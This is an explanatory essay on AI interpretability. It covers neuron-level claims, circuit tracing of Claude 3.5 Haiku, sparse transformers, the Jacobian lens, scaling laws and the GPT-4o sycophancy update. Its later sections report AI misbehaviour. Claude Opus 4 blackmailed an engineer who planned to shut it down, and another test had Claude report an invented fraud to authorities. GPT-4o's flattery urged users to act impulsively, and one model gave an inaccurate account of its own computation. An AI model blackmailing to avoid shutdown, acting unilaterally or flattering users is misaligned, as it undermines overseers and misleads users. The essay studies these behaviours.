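In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, including his own. By then he worked at Goodfire, an American interpretability startup. He had co-written the 2020 paper on neuron 4e:55 and later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically.

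He had seen the grid of images that activate 4e:55 hundreds of times. When he went back to it and spent a few seconds asking what one thing the images might have in common, his answer was a V shape. A cat's face comes to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes reduce its output. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron doesn't respond to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. Cammarata writes that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons like this, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

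Almost any set of things has something in common, so a clever description is weak evidence by itself. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, unintentionally illustrates this when it describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy manufactures. A description becomes more convincing when it correctly predicts responses to new inputs. The pool table and the bullet train support the V-shape description because they are neither cats nor cars, and the dobermann supports it because a detector of animal faces ought to respond to one. A better test would have someone who doesn't know the neuron's outputs pick out V-shaped and round objects in advance.

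Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature underlying both. This claim is more modest than saying the neuron only ever detected Vs.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's broader theory, which he calls recursive generalization, is that neurons acquire several meanings by gradually extending what they respond to. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This mixture would seem strange to a researcher who saw only the finished neuron, but each step led naturally to the next.

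In recursive generalization, concepts share a neuron because the network treats them as similar. This is almost the opposite of superposition, where unrelated concepts share neurons because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere. If recursive generalization is the right explanation, researchers may be able to work out why a neuron has the meanings it has, which they couldn't do if the mixture were arbitrary.

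In extracts quoted by the blog thezvi, Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier language model that seemed to respond to unrelated things. It responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded strings in web addresses and to some Bengali. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too. Other neurons have meanings that are hard to guess, such as the sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. He writes that neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common he has found.

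He thinks some neurons only look mixed because of poor tools or poor descriptions, and that some networks learned badly because of their design or training data, so he doesn't attribute every mixed neuron to recursive generalization. He calls polysemanticity "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". That seems fair for 4e:55, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since anyone can say that the observer of an unexplained neuron hasn't yet thought of the right explanation. His estimates of how many neurons remain unexplained are useful because they limit how often he can say this.

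### What the percentages measure

Cammarata gives new figures for two language models, GPT-2 XL (the largest version of GPT-2) and Qwen3-32B (a much newer model from Alibaba). The table shows these figures beside the result of OpenAI's 2023 project.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neurons, all 307,200 | Neurons, random sample of 500 | Neuron poles |
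| Standard | A short explanation captures over half of the variance | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

For Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about another 7% of neuron poles have two related jobs and that he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. He calls these audits preliminary, and the figures depend on the thresholds he chose. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

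A neuron pole is one end of a neuron's range of outputs, positive or negative. In GPT-2, the activation function flattens negative values, so nearly all of the activity is at the positive end. In Qwen3-32B, as in most recent language models, each neuron's output is the product of two numbers and can be far above or below zero. The two ends can affect the rest of the network in different ways, so it makes sense to describe them separately. But scoring poles instead of neurons also makes a high score easier to reach. If a neuron's positive end responds to apologies and its negative end to tax law, it counts as two poles with one job each, although the neuron as a whole has two unrelated jobs. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each end.

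The change of standard probably matters even more. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of neurons, and 5,203 of them captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's output (how much the output varies across the text). A neuron can fail this test and still have one main job. Suppose that, over 1,000 tokens, a neuron outputs 10 for the five tokens that contain "diy", 3 for a hundred assorted others, and zero for the rest. A person looking at its five strongest responses would say it has one main job, because "diy" causes all five. Yet "responds to diy" captures only about 37% of the variance, because the hundred weaker responses together contribute more variance than the five strong ones.

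The 1.7% and the 90% therefore come from different models, units, standards and tools, and thezvi rightly warns against reading them as a jump from one to the other. The two figures for GPT-2 XL are easier to compare because the model hasn't changed since 2019. The random sample of 500 neurons is also large enough, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Cammarata used modern AI tools this time, which may well write better explanations than GPT-4 did, but he also changed the standard, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is due to the tools. Scoring the new explanations of the same 500 neurons by the old measure of variance would show this. Running the audit on a network with random weights would also be useful, given what that test showed about the labels for sparse autoencoders.

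### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the essay's own examples are still polysemantic. The neuron for "diy" responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself". If these count as one meaning because one grew out of the other, most neurons may well have one meaning. But someone who wants to know what the neuron's output means on a particular sentence still has to find out which of the two it is responding to.

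Cammarata does not appear to have replied directly to Nanda, but parts of the essay address the point. Cammarata proposes treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar. He also questions whether counting meanings is useful. Hyperdimensional quotes him as saying that he used to think of neurons as "human-shaped nouns" but now thinks of them as controlling the flow of information, so the better question is what a neuron lets through and keeps out. This position is reasonable, but it weakens the headline figures, which are counts of meanings. If that is the better question, the share of neurons with one main job doesn't show how well researchers can answer it.

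Nanda's other worry, reported by Hindustan Times, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being sure they understand all of it. His example is a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Nobody would learn this from the images that activate either neuron. Even a small unexplained share of a network could matter. If 3% of its poles are not understood and are scattered at random, a calculation that uses 100 poles has only about a 5% chance of avoiding all of them.

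Cammarata, by contrast, expects explanations to get easier as they accumulate, as in a crossword, because each neuron's description has to fit those of the neurons around it. He also thinks larger models help, because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. He suggests that understanding a whole network may even be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about. The concept of deception, for example, probably consists of many smaller parts that a researcher would miss by searching for "deception" directly. A nearly complete map of the network would reduce Nanda's worry, but someone would still have to check combinations of neurons, which vastly outnumber the neurons themselves. Studying neurons this way might be most of what interpretability needs, though Cammarata calls this idea highly speculative.

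Even if he is right about neurons, networks may still use superposition elsewhere. Each of GPT-2 XL's 48 blocks has 6,400 neurons, which all write to a running list of only 1,600 numbers per token. If each neuron had its own meaning and later blocks needed to tell those meanings apart, their directions in that list would have to overlap. His evidence concerns what makes individual neurons respond, so it can't rule this out.

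Outside researchers can't yet check most of the figures. The essay has not been peer reviewed, and the technical paper meant to describe the language-model experiments does not appear to be out. Head Topics also reports the objection that a full understanding would have to explain how neurons connect to form circuits, groups of neurons that carry out a calculation together. Cammarata's proposal includes studying the data that flows between neurons, so he and his critics seem to agree that labels for single neurons would be only a start.

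## Studies that trace how a language model reaches an answer

To get beyond labels, a developer has to find out which parts of a network affect which others as it produces an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for this, called circuit tracing, in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier.

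### How circuit tracing works

The neurons in a transformer's MLPs are hard to interpret, so the researchers train a substitute for them. Like a sparse autoencoder, the substitute turns a token's running list at each layer into a small number of active features. It then uses those features to predict what the MLPs in that layer and all later layers will add to the list. The largest substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token.

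The substitute only approximates the MLPs. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model with a substitute, the most likely next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or gave one token a very high probability. For Haiku, the substitute predicted the MLPs' outputs with a normalised error of about 22%.

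To study a single prompt, the researchers add terms that correct the substitute's errors on that prompt. They also hold the attention shares at their values in the original model. The substitute's outputs then match the original model's exactly, although nobody can interpret the correction terms. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the corrections. Each feature is therefore a little like the loan score, but the sums are stacked on top of one another and hold for only one prompt.

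A diagram of all the contributions, called an attribution graph, can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Software removes the weak ones, which cuts the number of features about tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers manually group features with similar roles.

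The graph describes the substitute, and the original model may work differently, so the researchers test the graph by changing features in the original. In one example, Haiku had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features led to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". A model that had memorised the end of the sentence would not be expected to respond this way. The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route.

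### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition suits this method because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot which sums activate each feature. For 36 + 59, the graph shows several parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path deals only with the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". When the paths meet, they determine the answer, 95, because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

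The feature for the pair of digits works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such entries. Suppose a single unit adds up contributions from two numbers, becomes active if the total is above zero, and should detect sums equal to 5. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four contributions. If the unit is active for the first two sums, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, whose answers are 4 and 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step to detect a sum.

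The researchers then reversed the sign of some of these features in Haiku. Reversing "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98. The size path hardly changed, and the new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 would make the last digit 2, so the exact digits after an intervention don't always have a simple explanation.

Unexpectedly, the model also used the same addition-table feature to predict the year in a citation, where the text contains no sums. The citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998.

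When the researchers asked how Haiku had got 95, its reply instead described the method taught in schools, but the graph for this version of the question contained the same kinds of features as before.

| Step | Method in the model's reply | Paths in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | The pair 6 and 9 leads to "ends in 5" |
| Carrying | Carry the 1 | No separate step in the published account |
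| Size | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | A rough estimate near 92 |
| Result | 95 | The number near 92 that ends in 5 |

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate learning processes. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to calculate them through adjustments to its weights that improved its predictions. Someone who assumed that Haiku used the school method would correctly predict its answer of 95 but misunderstand how it reached that answer.

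The addition study also shows how easily researchers can mislabel a feature. When Ameisen and colleagues relied only on examples of text in which features were active, they made numerous mistakes. For instance, they thought the feature for the pair 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5. They corrected these mistakes using the plots of all 10,000 sums. Researchers can't make such a plot for a feature related to refusing harmful requests, so mistakes about it would be much harder to notice.

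### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, which the researchers call a biased sample, and even these cover only a small part of what the model did. They are good evidence that a given mechanism exists, but not that it is typical.

Many failures came from holding the attention shares fixed. The graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it, and sometimes the reason is what researchers need to know. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

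Correction terms caused other failures. One prompt, written in scrambled capitals, requested password-stealing software. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace the refusal to anything in the prompt because nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was a correction term. Suppressed features can also affect an answer without appearing in the graph, which shows only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To find this mechanism, the researchers had to compare prompts about known and unknown people.

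The substitute may also work differently from the original. When the researchers made the same change in both, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Interventions such as the Texas swap are therefore necessary, but they test only the broad outline of a graph.

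According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and, when the method works, usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Validation takes additional time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, mentions a few hours of work even for prompts of tens of words. Each graph explains one output token, so at two hours per graph, a reply of 500 tokens would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Most of those tokens would hardly be worth graphing, but the estimate shows roughly how far the method is from covering ordinary use.

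In the same summary, Anthropic writes plainly about its own models: "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Secrecy can't be the reason, because Anthropic has the weights, the training data and the staff who built the models. Two months later, the company released software for making attribution graphs of models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as partially revealing a model's steps.

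### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Circuit tracing approximates an existing model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models designed to be easier to understand. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

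The models learned from Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, replacing the output of every part outside the circuit with that part's average output. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

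Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit from an otherwise intact model badly damaged its performance on the task. This test matters because a set of parts may be able to do a task even if the full model does it another way.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough that a reader who understands the arithmetic of attention can check every step. An early MLP computes two quantities for the opening mark. The first detects a quotation mark and is positive for either kind. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first quantity as a key and the second as a value. When the model has to close the quotation, the head finds the opening mark by its key and copies the value that gives its type,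 which favours the matching mark.

Gao and colleagues found a second circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 0.15. One open bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1, so the model closes one bracket. Two in ten give 0.2, so it closes two. But two in 40 give only 0.05, so the model would wrongly close only one. When the researchers made a nested list very long, the model failed as they had predicted. It also failed when they put a stray bracket in a comment before the list. Both failures occurred in the full model, not just in the extracted circuit.

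This is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram. In Räz's terms, the researchers could anticipate how the output would change without running the model. The trick with long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability, which suggests those models count brackets in much the same way.

Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand. Each took about a day, even though they had picked tasks that looked simple. They are confident about the first circuit, reasonably confident about the second, and more tentative about the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. Even in the sparse models, parts of the more complex circuits serve several functions.

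With the number of weights held fixed, forcing more of them to zero made the models easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. This trade-off was less severe in larger models, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the level of the best commercial systems.

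To get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with links that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they altered the quantity that represented the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, so this is still a first attempt.

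A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), applies the idea to single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can each be explained, which is not true of a small dense model used for comparison. All four weights in the loan score can be explained individually.

### Words the model has not written

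*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July, takes a different approach by looking for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point, whether or not it does so. It does not examine most of the model's other workings.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, relies on measuring small effects. Suppose that adding 0.1 to one number in a token's list at a middle layer raises a number in the final list by 0.02 on one prompt and by 0.04 on another. The rates of change are 0.2 and 0.4, with an average of 0.3. The researchers compute such averages for every pair of numbers, over 1,000 prompts and over the current and all later tokens. The result for each layer is a table of rates called J. They then use it to read the list h at that layer:

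lens(h) = softmax(W × normalise(J × h))

W is the model's own decoding matrix, so the output is a ranking of words. A number may promote a word on one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt, so the lens uses averaging to find what tends to promote the word in general.

In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the numbers, but in the middle layers the lens ranked words such as "halfway" and "done" highly, which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. In another example, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed 9 and then 7.

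Changing the model's representations is more informative than reading them. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for the country's currency before the euro, it answered the franc instead of the peseta. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The readable representation therefore affects answers to questions about the language but not routine writing in it. Similarly, suppressing the strongest of these representations left the model's writing largely fluent but impaired its performance on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning.

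Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the global workspace, which, according to one theory of the human brain, makes a few pieces of information available to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) welcome the comparison as a landmark. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who developed a version of the theory. The commentators also point out that there is incomplete evidence for sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace, which is a signature of conscious access in people.

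The more important limit for a developer is that the lens covers little of the model. The representations it finds account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, although there are extensions for phrases, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. It can show that a 9 appeared before the model reached 7, but explaining how the model squared the 3 would require a method like circuit tracing.

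The lens can still reveal what the output doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 read fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "injection" ranked highly even where the reply didn't contain them. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Outside Anthropic, Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, and *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model.

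### The dispute over the field's aims

Gao and colleagues hold the most ambitious view, that the ultimate goal is to understand a model's computations completely. They accept that their method can't do this for the largest models. They plan to build a series of readable models, up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, and to look for the patterns they find in those models in frontier models too. The plan depends on large and small models using similar circuits. The bracket trick is a small piece of evidence that they do, at least when they have similar abilities. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, the plan would also be more realistic.

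Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the goal of explaining a large model through its parts in their 2025 essay *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. They regard large models as complex systems, like brains or the weather, and doubt that such an explanation could be short enough for a person to understand. They would rather study whole patterns of activity from the top down.

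Some of the best support for the critics' view comes from the researchers they criticise. Lindsey and colleagues call massive complexity their most consistent finding, and think that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms would need an overwhelmingly large graph. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". But Lindsey and colleagues also compare models to living cells, which biologists know a great deal about even though nobody can hold a complete description of one in mind. This comparison counters the claim that the research is pointless, but not the claim that complete understanding is out of reach.

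In 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after simpler probes did better at detecting harmful requests. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems, such as detecting when a model is lying, and would measure progress on concrete tasks.

The usual reply is that a probe finds only what someone has thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to write rhyming verse word by word and find a rhyme at the end. But the graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". A simple probe may be enough to confirm such planning, but only once researchers suspect it. This is a reasonable defence of open-ended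 exploration, though the researchers hadn't registered their expectations in advance, and they say their judgement that the method revealed things they wouldn't have guessed is subjective.

Nanda's worry about the parts left unexplained applies when researchers rely on partial understanding for safety. Lindsey and colleagues concede that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe. One possible answer is to understand fewer things more fully. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart to a large model only on a narrow set of cases, such as those involving deception or refusal, which would take far fewer resources than covering everything the model can do. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a large model.

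The opposing camps agree on more than their essays suggest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists what the field has yet to solve, and its co-authors include Batson and Lindsey of Anthropic and Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. Ameisen and colleagues cite it for the philosophy behind reverse-engineering, and describe their own work in four steps: split the network into parts, describe each part, work out how the parts interact, and test the result. Circuit tracing has a method for each step, but every method is incomplete, and the first step is in doubt if the features depend on the size of the substitute. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a single feature that makes Haiku write "during" and found only narrower ones, each active on some of their twelve prompts. The features seemed to become narrower as the size of the substitute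 increased.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI hope that AI systems will take over much of the work of reading circuits. That could remove the limit set by how much time people can spend on it, and Ameisen and colleagues wonder whether features might one day need to be interpretable only to an AI. Such features might be useful for catching faults. But if the resulting account of a model were too long for any person to follow, the developers would understand the model no better than before, and would also have to trust the AI that produced the account.

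## What developers predict, and what has surprised them

A developer can know a good deal about a model without being able to read its weights. A loan officer who had never seen her scorecard could still learn from a few thousand decisions that missed payments lower an applicant's chances of approval. Companies that build language models have far more output to learn from. How well they understand their models therefore depends partly on how well they can predict what a model will do. People often quote the companies' well-known statements on this subject without the qualifications.

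### The admissions in context

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are often alarmed to learn "that we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He contrasted language models with ordinary software, such as a food-delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. When a language model summarises a financial document, he wrote, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses one word over another. In a footnote, he says that developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. He compares them to a gardener who picks the species and puts up a trellis but can't predict the plant's exact shape.

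The essay was also an appeal for more interpretability research, which Anthropic hoped to turn into a commercial advantage. Its goal for 2027 was to detect most problems in a model reliably, and Amodei gave five to ten years for a dependable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems. Some of the coverage overstated these aims. Urbain reported in *Inner workings of AI an enigma*, a 2025 article for the news agency AFP, that Amodei was optimistic that the key to fully deciphering AI would be found within two years.

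Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make neural networks practical, made a similarly qualified admission in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). He said that researchers have "a very good idea of sort of roughly what it's doing", but that once a network gets really complicated, they know no more about what is going on than they know about a person's brain. When the interviewer objected that people had designed the system, Hinton replied that they had designed only the learning algorithm, which he likened to designing the principle of evolution.

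In *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* (Pomeroy and Whiting, 2026), Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, compares training to raising a young animal. Developers choose its experiences, he says, but "we don't really know what we're going to get". He is more pessimistic than Amodei about interpreting what happens inside neural networks. In a talk from October 2024, quoted by the Spanish technology site Xataka, he doubted that anyone would ever manage it. He hoped instead to break the process an AI uses to reach its answers into parts that people can interpret, and he has since started a project to build a different kind of system.

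In the statements above, the speakers say they know how they made the model and roughly what it does, but not its detailed mechanism. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) goes further, claiming that the chief executives and founders of the largest AI companies all agree that their models are a black box.

### Whether "nobody understands it" goes too far

"We know exactly how deep learning works", wrote Robin K. Hill, a computer science lecturer at the University of Wyoming, in a 2023 essay for Communications of the ACM. She called it a white box that crunches numbers. She was responding to Matt Welsh, who had written in the same magazine that nobody understands how large AI models work. People are puzzled, she argues, because they expect to find a unit for "wet nose" in a network that recognises dogs, though a network has no reason to divide the world as people do. Even people may recognise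 a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head while believing that they go by the nose and ears.

Hill is right about the arithmetic, and her warning about human concepts is useful, but neither point shows that nothing is left to understand. The woman with the pencil knew every step of GPT-2's calculation and still couldn't anticipate its output. That would be a gap in her understanding whatever concepts the network used. Hill also calls the search for meaningful units misguided. That looks too strong, because researchers have found units they can describe and have changed a model's answers by altering them.

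Mark Crovella, a computer scientist at Boston University, makes a similar point to Hill's but draws a more hopeful conclusion. He told Urbain that everything inside a model "is fully known to us" and that researchers need to discover the right way to examine it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains why this is difficult. Researchers can read every parameter and record every unit's activity, yet they can't use these numbers to predict the response to a new prompt. Models sometimes follow different procedures for slight variations of the same task. When researchers switch off one part, other parts may take over its function, so the experiment can make an important part look unimportant.

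Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer on technology, raises a different objection in *The Black Box Myth* (2025). He grants that Amodei's statement is accurate in context but objects to how companies use it, because mystery makes a product seem more impressive than an admission of poor control would. His main example is a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails from an engineer who was planning to shut it down and seemed to be having an affair. In 84% of runs, it threatened to blackmail him. Salvaggio finds nothing mysterious in this, because the prompt had set up a drama with two possible endings and the model wrote text that suited it.

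Bengio explains behaviour of this kind differently. He told Pomeroy and Whiting that a system given almost any mission has to survive to complete it, and so may resort to blackmail. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from examining the network. Salvaggio's explanation, that the model produces text that fits the prompt, is also rather broad. He applies it to another test, in which Claude reported an invented fraud to the authorities, and it could equally have explained a polite email to the engineer. To show that they understood the behaviour, Salvaggio or Bengio would have to predict which changes to the prompt would lower the 84% blackmail rate.

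### What scaling laws forecast

Developers make their most accurate predictions about a model's average error, measured by the loss (the average of −ln(p) for the tokens that actually came next). In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

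N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The first term is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Such formulas are called scaling laws. Other researchers later got somewhat different numbers from the same data, but the form of the equation has held up. The table shows the equation's predictions for three models. The last column is e^−loss, a kind of average of the probabilities the model gives to the right token.

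| Weights | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14.4% |

A developer can train several small models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate a large model's loss before training it. According to its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted that model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Few developers of classical models attempt similar forecasts.

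But the loss averages over everything in the text, so a developer can't tell from a forecast of it which abilities a larger model will gain. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 90% where a smaller one gave it 1%. The larger model can now do arithmetic, but this lowers its loss by only ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045, which is far too little to show up in the table. Predicting commas slightly better could lower the loss by the same amount.

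Steady improvement on single tokens can also look abrupt to a user. If a task needs ten correct tokens and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per token it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A developer who measured only finished answers might see almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump in ability.

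Some learning is abrupt, or at least seemed so to those who first saw it. MIT Technology Review (2024) describes experiments in which models apparently failed to learn a task and then, after much more training, suddenly learned it. Researchers named this grokking. Hattie Zhou, a researcher who wasn't involved, wondered whether anyone could ever be confident that a model had stopped learning.

Scaling laws also describe only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then tune the model to be helpful and pleasant, and this tuning produced one of the best-documented surprises.

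### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

In this kind of tuning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the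 changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how such a change can affect which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.9 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the ratings count for a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.66. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards it.

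OpenAI had several checks in place before the release.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good, but no test for release measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |

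OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers rather than the testers' impressions, and by Sunday 27 April this was clearly a mistake. It changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Lack of insight into the weights was only part of the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company writes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A test that presented the model with bad ideas and counted how often it praised them would probably have revealed the fault, and developers can run such a test without understanding the network. But a developer who can't interpret a model's weights has to think of every such test in advance, whereas someone who adds an input to the loan score can see which weights have changed.

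The developers explained the problem afterwards, and only in terms of incentives. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the fault to too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account is more specific, but it still says that the changes "may have played a part" and doesn't identify anything inside the model that had changed. The developers also concede that they can't predict every issue.

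### Misbehaviour learned from insecure code

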